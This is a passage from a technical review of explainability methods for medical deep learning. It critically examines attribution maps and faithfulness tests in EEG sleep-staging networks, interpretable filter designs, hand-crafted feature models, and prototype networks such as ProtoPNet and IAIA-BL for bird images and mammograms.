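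SleepXAI presents Grad-CAM maps of example epochs in which alpha rhythm, spindles, K-complexes and slow waves stand out in the expected stages. It did not test whether the network depended on those waveforms, and the network's design gives reason to doubt that it did. After the last convolutional layer, the encoder keeps only the largest value in each feature map. If a feature map has the values 5, 4 and 1 at three moments, only the 5 affects the stage score. Because of the averaging flaw that Draelos and Carin identified, Grad-CAM still colours the second moment 80% as strongly as the first. If both moments were spindles, an expert would see two highlighted, although a small change to the second would not change the stage score.

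The largest of these studies, *An explainable deep-learning model to stage sleep states in children* (Vaquerizo-Villar, Gutiérrez-Tobal and colleagues, 2023), used 1,637 recordings from the Childhood Adenotonsillectomy Trial (CHAT), whose participants were aged 5 to 10 and had suspected sleep apnoea. The network has 12 convolutional blocks and reads 120 seconds of one EEG channel at a time, covering the epoch to be scored, the two before it and the one after. On the quarter of the recordings held back for testing, it reached an accuracy of 86.9% and a kappa of 0.827. A second set of 980 recordings, from the University of Chicago, had no stage labels, so the team could check only the total sleep time and whether the maps looked similar.

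In both sets, the maps highlighted the manual's waveforms. They also highlighted some patterns that the manual doesn't use for these stages:

- Wake: beta waves (13–30 Hz)
- N1: beta waves giving way to low-amplitude mixed activity
- N2: a sharp deflection followed by a spindle
- REM: short high-frequency bursts, probably from scalp muscles

Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues propose these patterns as possible new hallmarks for scoring. The REM bursts are the most intriguing, because this network has no chin channel and may be detecting muscle activity that leaks into the EEG. But the paper presents only selected examples and does not test faithfulness. Deleting a pattern would show whether the network uses it, but finding out whether it could help a human scorer would require counting how often it occurs in each stage.

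The way they drew the maps adds some uncertainty. They computed a Grad-CAM map at every layer, rescaled each one and averaged them, because early layers highlighted short patterns and later layers highlighted longer ones. Rescaling gives each layer equal weight, even if its map had little to do with the score. The crisp outline of a spindle could therefore come from an early filter that responds to every spindle, even if the later layers did not use that particular spindle.

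Maps of misclassified epochs often contained features of two stages, and 55.1% of the errors fell within one epoch of a stage change. The maps could help technicians review doubtful epochs, although technicians can find most of the errors from the predicted probability alone. About a quarter of all epochs had a predicted probability below 80%, and these contained nearly three-quarters of the errors.

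### Maps for stroke patients

In the studies so far, the networks that staged sleep accurately also had plausible maps. *AI Generalisation Gap in Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging* (Bose, Maiti and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that performs poorly on stroke patients. It combines a convolutional encoder with a recurrent network that reads nine consecutive epochs. Trained and tested on typical sleepers from the Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS), it was 87.8% accurate. The SHHS-trained network was only 55.1% accurate on 100 patients who had had an ischaemic stroke, many of whom also had sleep apnoea. Training on the stroke patients' own recordings raised this to 74.7%.

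Clinicians examined Grad-CAM maps from four of the patients and found that those for the SHHS-trained network often highlighted diffuse slowing, bursts of delta waves, or movement and electrode artefacts instead of spindles and K-complexes. Bose and colleagues conclude that the network focuses on the wrong parts of the signal. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test whether the maps were faithful. They could have checked this directly by replacing the highlighted artefacts with clean EEG and running the network again.

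The two published examples show why a map shouldn't be trusted just because it looks right. In one, the network chose the correct stage, but the map highlighted irrelevant activity. In the other, the map highlighted areas close to the K-complexes and spindles, but the network chose the wrong stage.

The failure may also have a cause that a map over the trace would not reveal. The patients' sleep stages follow a different order, with 35% of transitions out of N2 leading to Wake, compared with 16% in healthy sleepers. A recurrent network can learn the usual order from healthy people and apply it where it doesn't hold. Differences in recording equipment between hospitals may also have contributed. Whatever the maps show, the drop in accuracy is good evidence that the network needs checking before it is used on such patients.

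### The shares of EEG, eye and muscle signals

When a network takes several channels, its attribution map can be reduced to one number per channel. Ellis, Sendi and colleagues did this with LRP in *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* (2023). They trained a convolutional network on one EEG, one eye and one chin channel from 22 people with insomnia, each recorded once on placebo and once on the sleeping drug temazepam. The network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed epochs and false detections, ranged from 40% for N1 to 73% for N2.

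A channel's share is the sum of the absolute values of its 3,000 relevances, divided by the same sum for all channels. A channel can therefore have a large share but a small net contribution. For example, if the EEG has relevances of 5 and −4 and the eye channel has 2 and 1, the EEG's share is 9/12, or 75%, but its net contribution is 1, compared with 3 for the eye channel.

Ellis and colleagues compared these shares with the effect of replacing a whole channel. This is a coarse test of faithfulness, since it covers the ranking of channels but not the timing within them, though it is more than the Grad-CAM studies attempted. All the methods ranked EEG first for N2 and N3. For N1, both kinds of replacement test and two of the three LRP settings ranked the eye channel first. For REM, the replacement tests ranked EEG first, then eye, then muscle, and only one LRP setting, the ε-rule with a small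 ε, gave the same order. The other two settings were the ε-rule with ε = 100, which absorbs much of the relevance as it is propagated back through the network, and a rule that propagates only positive relevance.

*An Explainable Deep Learning Approach for Multimodal Electrophysiology Classification* (Ellis, Carbajal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same group, used LRP and found the eye channel most important for REM. This result fits the scoring manual better, but that doesn't make it more likely to be faithful to the model.

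The finding that muscle signals hardly mattered for any stage is less secure than the agreement between methods suggests, because both methods could miss a network that relies on low muscle tone, as in the toy REM example. Ellis and colleagues standardised each channel, so a quiet chin signal in REM is a row of values near zero. LRP with a small ε is nearly the same as gradient times input in this ReLU network, so it gives these values almost no relevance. Replacing them with zeros also barely changes the input. Pasting a waking chin signal into REM epochs would test whether the network relies on low muscle tone.

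*Channel Contribution In Deep Learning Based Automatic Sleep Scoring* addresses the same problem by applying LRP after training and also by using a channel-attention network with a built-in weight for each channel. These weights are part of the computation but, like attention weights on a slide, they don't show whether a channel supports the chosen stage.

### Turning relevance over time into relevance by frequency

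In *A Gradient-based Spectral Explainability Method for EEG Deep Learning Classifiers*, Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2021) tried to identify which frequency bands a network uses to classify raw EEG. They applied LRP to the trace, then examined the frequencies in the resulting relevance scores. They found that delta (the slowest waves), beta and gamma (above about 30 Hz) were the most important bands overall, and that age and sex affected the results for most stages and bands. They did not report a test of faithfulness.

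The spectrum of a relevance trace can be misleading, because multiplying one wave by another changes the frequency. Take the toy spindle detector and a 12 Hz burst with an amplitude of 20. Over the half-second that determines the logit, the gradient is 0.01 · sin(2π · 12t), so gradient times input is

R(t) = 0.2 · sin²(2π · 12t) = 0.1 − 0.1 · cos(2π · 24t)

The 50 samples add up to 5, as they should, but the trace is a half-second hump with a 24 Hz ripple. Its spectrum has one peak near zero and another at 24 Hz, with nothing at 12 Hz. By this measure, a detector built for spindles would appear to rely on delta and beta waves. This effect could partly explain the ranking that Ellis and colleagues found, although a model that really used delta and beta waves would produce the same ranking.

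A safer calculation changes the description of the signal before assigning relevance. Any epoch is a sum of waves bₖ(t) with amplitudes cₖ. The relevance of wave k is its amplitude times the rate at which the logit changes with that amplitude:

Rₖ = cₖ · Σₜ bₖ(t) · ∂S/∂xₜ

This is equivalent to adding a first layer that builds the voltages from the waves. The total attribution stays the same, and in the toy detector nearly all of the 5 goes to waves close to 12 Hz. But the waves last the whole epoch, so the attributions to them have no position in time. Dividing the epoch into half-second windows restores the timing, but then the method can only separate frequencies at least about 2 Hz apart. Networks with fixed filters for known rhythms don't need this conversion, because the band of each filter is known in advance.

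Spectral perturbation, a more direct method, converts an epoch into frequencies, removes or scrambles one band, converts the result back into a trace and runs the network again. In the toy detector, removing 11–16 Hz lowers the logit from 3 to about −2, while removing the delta band leaves it unchanged.

Ellis and colleagues object that perturbation can create signals unlike any in the training data, so the explanation may be wrong. Real EEG has some activity at every frequency, so an epoch with none between 11 and 16 Hz is very unusual. Filtering also distorts sharp waveforms such as K-complexes, whose abrupt edges contain many frequencies. The score may then fall because the signal is unusual, rather than because the network used the missing band as evidence. Their other objection, that these methods describe the network only on average, is easier to answer, because a researcher can perturb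 a single epoch and record the change, as they later did with whole channels.

In that later study, Ellis and colleagues tried to make the replacement more natural. They filled the channel with faint random noise and a weak 50 Hz wave instead of zeros, to imitate the power-line hum that a disconnected electrode picks up. But at 100 samples per second, a 50 Hz wave has only two samples per cycle. Depending on where the samples fall, it either alternates between two values or disappears. The new filling often had a larger effect than zeros, which they regard as an advantage. It could equally mean that the noise was less like the network's training data.

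Because LRP never alters the recording, it avoids unnatural signals but can't show whether the network's output would change without a given frequency band. The best evidence that the network uses a band would be that the band ranks high by relevance and that replacing it with the same band from another real epoch lowers the score.

### Scoring maps against the manual's frequency bands

Sandhu and colleagues replaced inspection by eye with a number. They filtered each epoch to the band that the manual associates with its stage, such as 12–15 Hz for N2 or 0.5–4 Hz for N3, and measured the band's strength at each of the 3,000 samples. They then computed the rank correlation between this strength and the attribution scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the map and the band put all the samples in the same order. These are the averages for SleepXAI on the Sleep-EDF recordings:

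| Method | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.092 | 0.118 | 0.204 | 0.290 | 0.199 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.075 | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.139 |
| SHAP | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.230 | 0.084 |
| Plain gradient | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.121 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

Sandhu and colleagues call this "attribution fidelity", but it measures plausibility, because it compares the map with the manual rather than with the network. They report that integrated gradients ranks first and SHAP second in every setting, but their results only partly support this ranking. DeepLIFT scores higher than SHAP in four of the five stages here. In DREAMT, a second dataset of 100 adults grouped by the severity of their sleep apnoea, SHAP scores higher than integrated gradients for N3 in the mild group.

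The scores are low partly because the measure gives low values for short events, even when the map marks them correctly. A map that marks a one-second spindle perfectly and is zero everywhere else would have a rank correlation of only about 0.31 with the band's strength, because that strength still varies over the other 29 seconds. Compared with 0.31, the score of 0.204 for N2 is fairly good.

The higher scores for N3 warrant more suspicion. Integrated gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT all multiply by the input, so their scores tend to be large where the voltage is large, and in N3 most of the voltage comes from delta waves. A map of signal amplitude alone would probably match the delta band well without using the network. The plain gradient doesn't multiply by the input, and its N3 score is almost zero. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on amplitude, but leave randomisation tests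 and comparisons with amplitude-only maps to future work. They also didn't run a removal test, although earlier studies had done so on EEG from brain-computer interfaces.

The DREAMT results add to the doubt, because a closer match to the manual didn't mean better staging. Integrated gradients matched delta waves best in people without apnoea (0.314), where the network was worst at recognising N3, with an F1 score of 33%. In severe apnoea the match was weaker (0.222), but the F1 score was 48%. Sandhu and colleagues trained a separate network for each group, so these results compare four networks and don't establish a firm trend.

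All five methods also explain the score computed before the CRF is applied. If the CRF then changes the predicted stage because of the neighbouring stages, the map explains the initial prediction rather than the final one.

### Attention between epochs

The spindle that decides an epoch's stage may lie in the previous epoch, so a map limited to a single epoch may omit it. Attention-based networks can cover more than one epoch. Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues describe SleepTransformer, which has attention weights both within and between epochs and was 87.7% accurate on recordings from 5,791 adults. They report that its weights highlighted sleep-relevant EEG features, which again is a finding about plausibility.

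Attention weights between epochs could show that the network used the previous 30 seconds when it scored an N2 epoch that had no spindle. But they don't show whether an epoch counted for or against the chosen stage. In newer designs such as NeuroSleepNet, the attention weights apply to the output of convolutional layers, where each feature may already combine information from a longer stretch of EEG.

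### When human scorers disagree

Unlike faithfulness tests, comparisons with the manual also depend on labels from human scorers. Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which scorers agreed at a kappa of about 0.76 in adults. They also cite an AASM scoring programme in which average agreement was 90.5% for REM, 85.2% for N2, 84.1% for Wake, 67.4% for N3 and 63.0% for N1. If an N1 map doesn't match the expected waveforms, another scorer might have labelled that epoch Wake or N2.

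For N3, the disagreement may often be about how much slow-wave activity an epoch contains. The manual's 20% threshold is 6 seconds of a 30-second epoch, and two scorers can see the same waves and measure 5.5 and 6.5 seconds. An attribution map would highlight those waves in either case, so it can't settle which label is right. A map of the difference between the N3 and N2 logits would at least show what raised one stage's score above the other's.

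A central facility reviewed all the labels for the CHAT recordings, so the network could learn that facility's scoring habits. Its kappa of 0.827 on those recordings can't be compared directly with the figure of 0.76, which measures agreement between different scorers, and doesn't show that the network scores better than people do. Some patterns in the network's maps may also reflect the facility's habits.

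## Sleep staging networks built from known rhythms and scoring rules

An attribution map over a raw EEG trace can't show which frequency the network responded to. Some researchers avoid this problem by restricting each filter in the first layer to a single rhythm, so that anyone can read off its frequency. The later layers are usually ordinary ones, so knowing these frequencies only partly explains the network's decision.

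### Filters with two or three adjustable numbers

An ordinary filter that covers two seconds of EEG at 100 samples per second has 200 weights, and training can set each of them freely. A sinc filter has only two adjustable numbers, a lower cut-off frequency f₁ and an upper one f₂, which fix all of its weights:

g(t) = [sin(2πf₂t) − sin(2πf₁t)] / (πt)

Here t is the time in seconds from the filter's centre, and the value at t = 0 is 2(f₂ − f₁). An infinitely long filter of this shape would pass every frequency between f₁ and f₂ equally and block all others. A real filter has finite length, which blurs the edges of the band. If training changes the cut-offs from 8 and 12 Hz to 11 and 16 Hz, the filter moves from the alpha band to the spindle band.

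A Gabor kernel is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope and has three adjustable numbers:

G(t) = exp(−π(t − u)² / |σ|) · cos(2πft)

Here f is the frequency of the wave, σ sets the width of the envelope, and u sets its position. If training ends with f = 13, σ = 0.25 and u = 0, the envelope stays above half its height for about half a second, the minimum length of a sleep spindle. The table shows this kernel's peak output for steady waves with an amplitude of 20 microvolts.

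| Input wave | Peak output |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz, slow wave | Almost 0 |
| 10 Hz, typical alpha | 0.4 |
| 12.5 Hz, fast alpha | 411 |
| 13 Hz, spindle | 500 |
| 15 Hz, fast spindle | 22 |

This kernel measures activity near 13 Hz. Calling it a spindle detector is reasonable because it does not respond to slow waves or most alpha, but it barely responds to a 15 Hz spindle and responds strongly to the fast alpha of someone who is awake. Whether the activity it measures is a spindle depends on what else is in the epoch.

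### The network of Niknazar and Mednick

*A multi-level interpretable sleep stage scoring system by infusing experts' knowledge* (Niknazar and Mednick, 2022) applies 32 two-second Gabor kernels to one EEG channel and 8 to one eye channel. The 40 kernels have 120 adjustable parameters, while 40 ordinary filters of the same length would have 8,000.

A mixing layer combines the kernels' outputs at each moment into 256 signals. Five more convolutional layers and three fully connected layers then turn these into a score for each sleep stage. A second network, with two recurrent layers, takes the scores for nine consecutive epochs and outputs the final stage prediction.

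To measure a kernel's effect on a sleep stage's score, Niknazar and Mednick multiply the kernel's output at each moment by the gradient of the score with respect to that output, with negative gradients set to zero. This is close to gradient times input, but applied to rhythms instead of voltages. They then square the products and sum them over the epoch. The system can be interpreted at four levels.

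| Level | What it shows | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Each kernel's effect across all stages | A slow-wave kernel had the largest effect |
| Stage | Each kernel's effect within one stage | The spindle-like kernel had more effect in N2 than in N3; a 4 Hz kernel ranked first in over half of REM epochs |
| Signal | The balance of EEG and eye kernels, and whether neighbouring epochs changed the stage | Eye kernels had relatively more effect in N1 and REM |
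| Moment | When each kernel had its effect | In one N2 epoch, two spindles stood out, near seconds 20 and 23 |

Most of this fits the scoring manual, except for the paper's statement that the spindle-like kernel ranks first in more than half of N1 epochs. Spindles are a mark of N2, so "N1" may be a mistake for "N2".

Matching kernels to waveforms also takes some judgement. Niknazar and Mednick put spindles at 15–18 Hz, while the manual puts them at 11–16 Hz, so a 13 Hz kernel counts as a spindle detector only under the manual's definition. Nine of the 32 EEG kernels became nearly identical slow-wave filters, and only three of those had much effect. Another five never learned a useful shape.

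The main dataset, from the Sleep-EDF collection, had 153 recordings from 78 healthy people aged 25 to 101. Two smaller datasets had 20 recordings each.

| Data and test | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF, people not in the training data | 90.1% | 0.81 |
| Sleep-EDF, a different night from people in the training data | 92.3% | 0.85 |
| EDF-20 | 93.9% | 0.88 |
| EDF-20, EEG channel only | 92.7% | 0.85 |
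| EDF-20, ordinary filters in place of Gabor kernels | 84% | 0.77 |
| DREAMS | 88.1% | 0.84 |

The comparison with ordinary filters is the most useful result because only the filters changed. Restricting them cut the errors from 16% to about 6%, so the more readable network was also more accurate here. But EDF-20 is small, and the network with ordinary filters overfitted, learning details of the training recordings that didn't carry over to new ones. Cutting 8,000 adjustable numbers to 120 helps most in that situation, so the advantage could shrink or disappear with thousands of recordings.

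The comparison with other groups' networks, such as 82.0% for DeepSleepNet, is much weaker. About 70% of the epochs in EDF-20 are Wake, because the recordings run through the day, so labeling every epoch "Wake" would be about 70% accurate. Many other studies, including DeepSleepNet, keep only 30 minutes of wakefulness on either side of sleep. Still, the Gabor network's confusion matrix implies that it staged about 88% of the sleep epochs correctly, so its results aren't only due to easy Wake epochs.

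The kernel effects also describe only the first network's scores, which the second, recurrent network can override. On new people, the first network alone reached 84.7%, and adding the recurrent network raised this to 90.1%. When the recurrent network changed Wake to N1, it was wrong 80% of the time, and the kernels would not show why it made the change.

### Long filters without a fixed shape

Restricting filters to known rhythms may prevent a network from finding anything new. Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures*, object to filters that extract only one specific band for this reason. They let training set the weights freely, but make the first-layer filters long enough to show a rhythm when inspected afterwards. Each filter has 50 weights and covers half a second, whereas a filter of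 three weights covers only 0.03 seconds.

Researchers adapted a sleep-staging network and applied it to EEG from 30 people with depression and 28 without. They trained each design on 50 different splits of the data, which gave 1,000 filters, computed each filter's frequency spectrum, and sorted the filters into three groups. Using 50 splits is a strength because equally good networks can rely on different features. The interpretable designs were slightly less accurate than an ordinary network.

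Ellis and colleagues then compared how strongly each group of filters responded in patients and in controls. A difference in response shows that the recordings differ in the rhythm those filters detect, but not that the network used this difference, because later layers can give a filter's output little or no weight.

### Compact networks that follow the scorer's steps

Guo and Sun's *SomnoNet* follows the order in which human scorers work, but does not build in the waveforms they look for. The network divides each epoch into short segments, summarises each segment with convolutional layers, then combines the segments within the epoch and the epochs within the night. Each filter has only three weights, spaced up to five samples apart, so none can be read on its own as a spindle or a slow wave.

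SomnoNet has about 430,000 parameters, compared with 21 million for DeepSleepNet, and a reduced version has 49,000. Using one EEG channel, the full network was 80.9% accurate on the 994 people in Physio2018 and 88.0% accurate on 5,793 people in the Sleep Heart Health Study. The reduced version was about half a percentage point less accurate on each dataset. A small network is easier to run on a portable device, but 49,000 parameters are still far too many for a person to follow.

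Guo and Sun also tried a final step that is easier to interpret, in which the network predicts a sleep stage for each segment and averages the predictions. Readers can then see which seconds favoured N2, for example. On one part of Physio2018, this version was 73.2% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the version that models the order of segments and epochs. That is a large loss of accuracy, although much of it probably comes from ignoring the neighbouring epochs.

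*Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism* describes a network that ends in a similar way, giving each stage a likelihood at every moment and averaging these over the epoch. Averaging discards timing, which matters under the manual's rule for spindles in N2. Even so, it made the network easier to train and more accurate.

### Expert rules inside a learned space

The scoring manual is often too vague to program directly. It refers to "low-amplitude mixed-frequency" activity, for instance, without giving a threshold. Al-Hussaini, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SLEEPER*, therefore wrote 240 simple rules with several thresholds each, such as more than 3, 6, 12 or 18 seconds of spindles in a pair of channels, and kept the 96 that best separated the stages. SLEEPER then works in four steps:

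1. Train a convolutional network to stage sleep from nine EEG, eye and muscle channels, then remove its last layer. Each epoch becomes a list of 2,496 numbers, its embedding.
2. For each rule, add up the embeddings of all training epochs that satisfy it. The sum is the rule's prototype.
3. Compare a new epoch's embedding with all 96 prototypes, using the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Give the 96 similarities to a shallow decision tree or a logistic regression, which picks the stage.

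SLEEPER reached an AUC of about 0.85 and a kappa of about 0.7 on recordings of 2,000 patients from Massachusetts General Hospital and 100 from a public collection. A sleep technician can follow the tree's branches but may misunderstand what they test. A branch labelled "more than 6 seconds of spindles" tests whether an epoch's embedding resembles those of epochs with that much spindle activity.

The prototype for this rule may simply represent N2, because most epochs with many spindles are N2 and the network learned its embedding by separating stages. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the prototype is (3, 1). A new N2 epoch with K-complexes but no spindles might have the embedding (2, 1). Its cosine similarity to the prototype is 7 / (√10 · √5) = 0.99, so the tree would treat it as rich in spindles. A tree trained on whether each epoch meets each rule would not have this problem.

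Prototypes don't have to come from written rules. Pei (2024), in *WaveSleepNet*, lets the network learn characteristic waves for each stage.

### Does the network use the filters?

A kernel can respond to a spindle without affecting the predicted sleep stage. Suppose two kernels respond to the same spindle with outputs of 500 and 400, and the later layers multiply the first by 0.01 and the second by 0. Both kernels look like spindle detectors, but only the first can change the stage's score. Niknazar and Mednick's effect measure correctly gives the second kernel an effect of zero, because its gradient is zero.

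The gradient measure can overstate a kernel's importance when another kernel can replace it. Suppose two kernels output 500 and 400, and the score is 0.01 times the larger output. The measure assigns 5 to the first kernel and 0 to the second, but deleting the first lowers the score only from 5 to 4, because the score then depends on the second. This is a realistic concern because the network has nine nearly identical slow-wave kernels. The measure also discards negative gradients, so it can't show, for example, that a lack of spindles favoured REM. Niknazar and Mednick acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

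The later layers can also change how a kernel's output affects the decision. They might subtract activity at 20 Hz from the output at 13 Hz, so that a spindle raises the N2 score but a burst of muscle noise doesn't. It would then be fair to call the kernel a spindle detector, but that wouldn't fully explain how the network reaches its decision.

The direct check is to delete filters from the trained network and count how many stages change. None of the three groups that built networks with readable filters or readable endings reports doing this:

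- Niknazar and Mednick replaced the whole Gabor layer and retrained the network, which tests the design and not the use of any one kernel.
- Ellis and colleagues deleted EEG channels and frequency bands from the input.
- Guo and Sun deleted segments. Removing the features of the top-ranked 20% changed 6.0% of the predictions, compared with 2.3% for random segments. This supports their maps over time but not any claim about rhythms.

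Deleting a Gabor kernel would be easy. One could fix the spindle-like kernel's output at its average value and count how many N2 epochs the network then assigns to a different stage. One could then repeat the test on all kernels of similar frequency at once, in case one compensates for the loss of another.

### Hand-made features and a simple classifier

A readable sleep stager may not need a deep network. In *Do Not Sleep on Traditional Machine Learning*, Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022) computed 131 standard features from two EEG channels, an eye channel and a chin channel. The features include the share of power in each frequency band and the number of times the signal crosses zero. They computed these over several windows around each epoch, giving 1,048 features, and fed them into either a logistic regression or boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting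 the errors of those before it).

They compared the results with those of published networks, mostly by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five sleep stages. All the networks in this table were trained only on the dataset in question.

| Dataset | Hand-made features | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF, 20 people | Macro-F1 0.809 (logistic regression) | 0.809 (XSleepNet) |
| Sleep-EDF with temazepam or placebo, 22 people | Macro-F1 0.795 (boosted trees) | 0.786 (RobustSleepNet) |
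| Sleep-EDF, 78 people | Accuracy 83.1% (boosted trees) | 84.0% (XSleepNet) |
| MASS, 62 people | Macro-F1 0.817 (boosted trees) | 0.847 (SimpleSleepNet) |

Once the features are ready, the logistic regression fits in under a minute on an ordinary processor. Van Der Donckt and colleagues also question whether small gains in accuracy matter when human scorers agree on only about 83% of epochs.

Deep networks still lead on the two larger datasets, some with fewer channels. Ellis and colleagues add that hand-made features limit the information a model can use. This performance is a convincing reason to use deep networks where a hospital has thousands of recordings and accuracy is the main concern. It is a less convincing reason to use networks promoted for their readability, since their designers have to justify the extra layers against a model that has none.

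Van Der Donckt and colleagues concede that their models aren't fully transparent either. Activity at 12–16 Hz, the band that contains most spindles, enters the feature list as a share of total power and as a ratio to delta power. With two EEG channels and eight windows, that makes 32 overlapping features, whose weights may have opposite signs. Haufe and colleagues showed that large weights may also just cancel noise. But in the logistic regression, a reader can sum the 32 contributions to get exactly what they added to the logit, which isn't possible with the Gabor network's effect scores.

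The approach also works beyond sleep. *KnowEEG* (Sahota, Mohammadi Foumani and colleagues, 2025) computes 783 features per electrode, adds measures of how electrodes vary together, and trains a modified random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its reported results are comparable to or better than those of leading networks on five tasks, including detecting abnormal EEG and emotions. For telling open eyes from closed ones, the most important features came from the back of the head, where alpha is strongest. With 14 electrodes, however, the model has 10,962 features before filtering, and a ranking of their overall importance doesn't explain how the trees combined them for one recording.

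## Prototypes, concepts and additive scores

Prototype networks, concept bottlenecks and additive models make the end of a network readable, whereas fixed-frequency filters make the start readable. Their last step is a short calculation from quantities that a clinician can inspect: similarities to stored examples, scores for named findings, or scores for small regions. That step needs no separate explanation, but its inputs still come from ordinary convolutional layers.

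### How a prototype network reaches a score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet to identify bird species. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers at each position. The network also stores ten lists of the same length for every class, called prototypes. If d² is the squared distance between a prototype and the list at one position, their similarity is

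s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the two lists are identical. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the grid, sⱼ, and adds these up with a weight for each class c:

S_c = Σⱼ w_cⱼ · sⱼ

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored woodpecker head, and the wing had a similarity of 4.4 to a stored wing. With weights of 1, these two matches add 10.9 to the woodpecker logit.

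Training has three stages, which can repeat. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes so that each image has at least one position close to a prototype of its own class and none close to the prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest list from a real training image of the same class, so the software can show the user that image. The third adjusts the final weights and pushes those between a prototype and the other classes towards zero, which reduces reasoning such as "it is a woodpecker because it isn't a sparrow".

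To show where a match occurred, the software enlarges the similarity grid to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

### IAIA-BL on mammograms

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to classify the margins of breast masses. A circumscribed margin is sharply defined, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has thin lines radiating from it, which often indicate cancer. The unmodified ProtoPNet was accurate on the validation images, but its maps highlighted areas with no medical relevance to the margin.

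IAIA-BL makes two main changes. It averages the nine highest similarities in its 14 × 14 grid instead of taking only the highest, because spicules can appear all around a mass. It also adds a training penalty based on a radiologist's markings. The penalty applies when a prototype of the correct class has high similarity outside the marked area, or when a prototype of another class has high similarity anywhere. Only 30 images had detailed markings of the margin. For the others, the penalty used a rectangle around the mass.

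The data consisted of 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University. The team excluded the 579 masses with obscured margins, because this finding usually calls for more imaging, and 41 of a rare type. Of the remaining 516 images, 78 formed the test set. A network trained on this reduced dataset has no category for about half of the original masses.

On average, 94% of the area that IAIA-BL's prototypes highlighted lay within the lesion region, compared with 51% for ProtoPNet and 45% for Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary VGG-16 network. Within the radiologist's detailed markings, the figures were 41%, 24% and 21%. These are localization scores, and IAIA-BL's training rewarded it for this kind of overlap.

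Barnett and colleagues conclude that the other two networks use information from outside the lesion and shouldn't be used in practice. The Grad-CAM maps are weak evidence for this. Their VGG-16 ends in several fully connected layers, so the averaging flaw that Draelos and Carin identified can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network didn't use. Covering the tissue around the lesion and running VGG-16 again would have been a better test.

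IAIA-BL's margin labels matched one radiologist's at a kappa of 0.74, which is higher than the 0.48 to 0.65 that earlier studies found between radiologists. But that radiologist also labelled the margins in the training data, so the network could have learned one person's habits. The team did not test whether IAIA-BL helps radiologists and suggested a reader study as future work.

### The rectangle is another attribution map

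The model uses a prototype's similarity score to compute its output, but not the rectangle drawn around the match. Like Grad-CAM, the software that draws the rectangle enlarges a coarse grid as if each value described the pixels beneath it. But in IAIA-BL, each value is computed through layers of VGG-16 and can depend on a square up to 196 pixels wide, which is most of an image 224 pixels wide.

For the same reason, IAIA-BL's penalty can't guarantee that the network stops using a shortcut. The penalty moves high similarities to positions over the lesion, but the values at those positions can still depend on tissue elsewhere.

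Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested the rectangles on photographs of birds and cars. They deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured the change in similarity. SmoothGrad multiplied by the input and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to prototypes both found the important pixels better than the enlarged grid did.

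The difference can change what a user believes about the model. In one example, the network seemed from the enlarged grid to be comparing tree branches, but the more faithful maps showed that the bird contributed too. A hospital could reject a sound network because a rectangle was drawn in the wrong place. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise maps hid a real shortcut.

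Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, changed only the pixels outside the rectangle, choosing the changes that would lower the prototype's similarity most. If the similarity is g before the change and g′ after it, the relative loss is

(g − g′) / g

A loss of 0 would mean that the rectangle contained everything the match depended on. In one example the loss was 75%, so the match also depended on pixels outside the rectangle. The test searches for the noise that causes the largest loss, and such noise is unlikely to occur in a real mammogram.

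They also propose running each image through the network twice during training, the second time with everything outside the matched region masked, and penalizing any difference between the two similarity maps. This addresses the cause of the problem, whereas a more faithful map only shows the problem more accurately.

### Similar to the network, different to a person

Even if the rectangle were placed correctly, the regions ProtoPNet scores as similar might not look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by altering photographs of birds by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, too little for a person to notice. In their examples, a prototype of a bird's head then matched another bird's stomach with a very high score. The network still identified the species correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal that the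 explanation no longer made sense.

Their other experiment is closer to hospital conditions. They heavily compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species. For those species, the network found strong matches in compressed test images. When the researchers supplied the uncompressed versions, which look nearly the same to a person, the similarities fell sharply and accuracy dropped. The network had used the traces of compression, but its explanation showed only two patches of bird side by side.

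The same could happen if one hospital compresses its images more than another and also treats sicker patients. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* states that such models are robust to noise and compression artefacts, but these results contradict that for ProtoPNet. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

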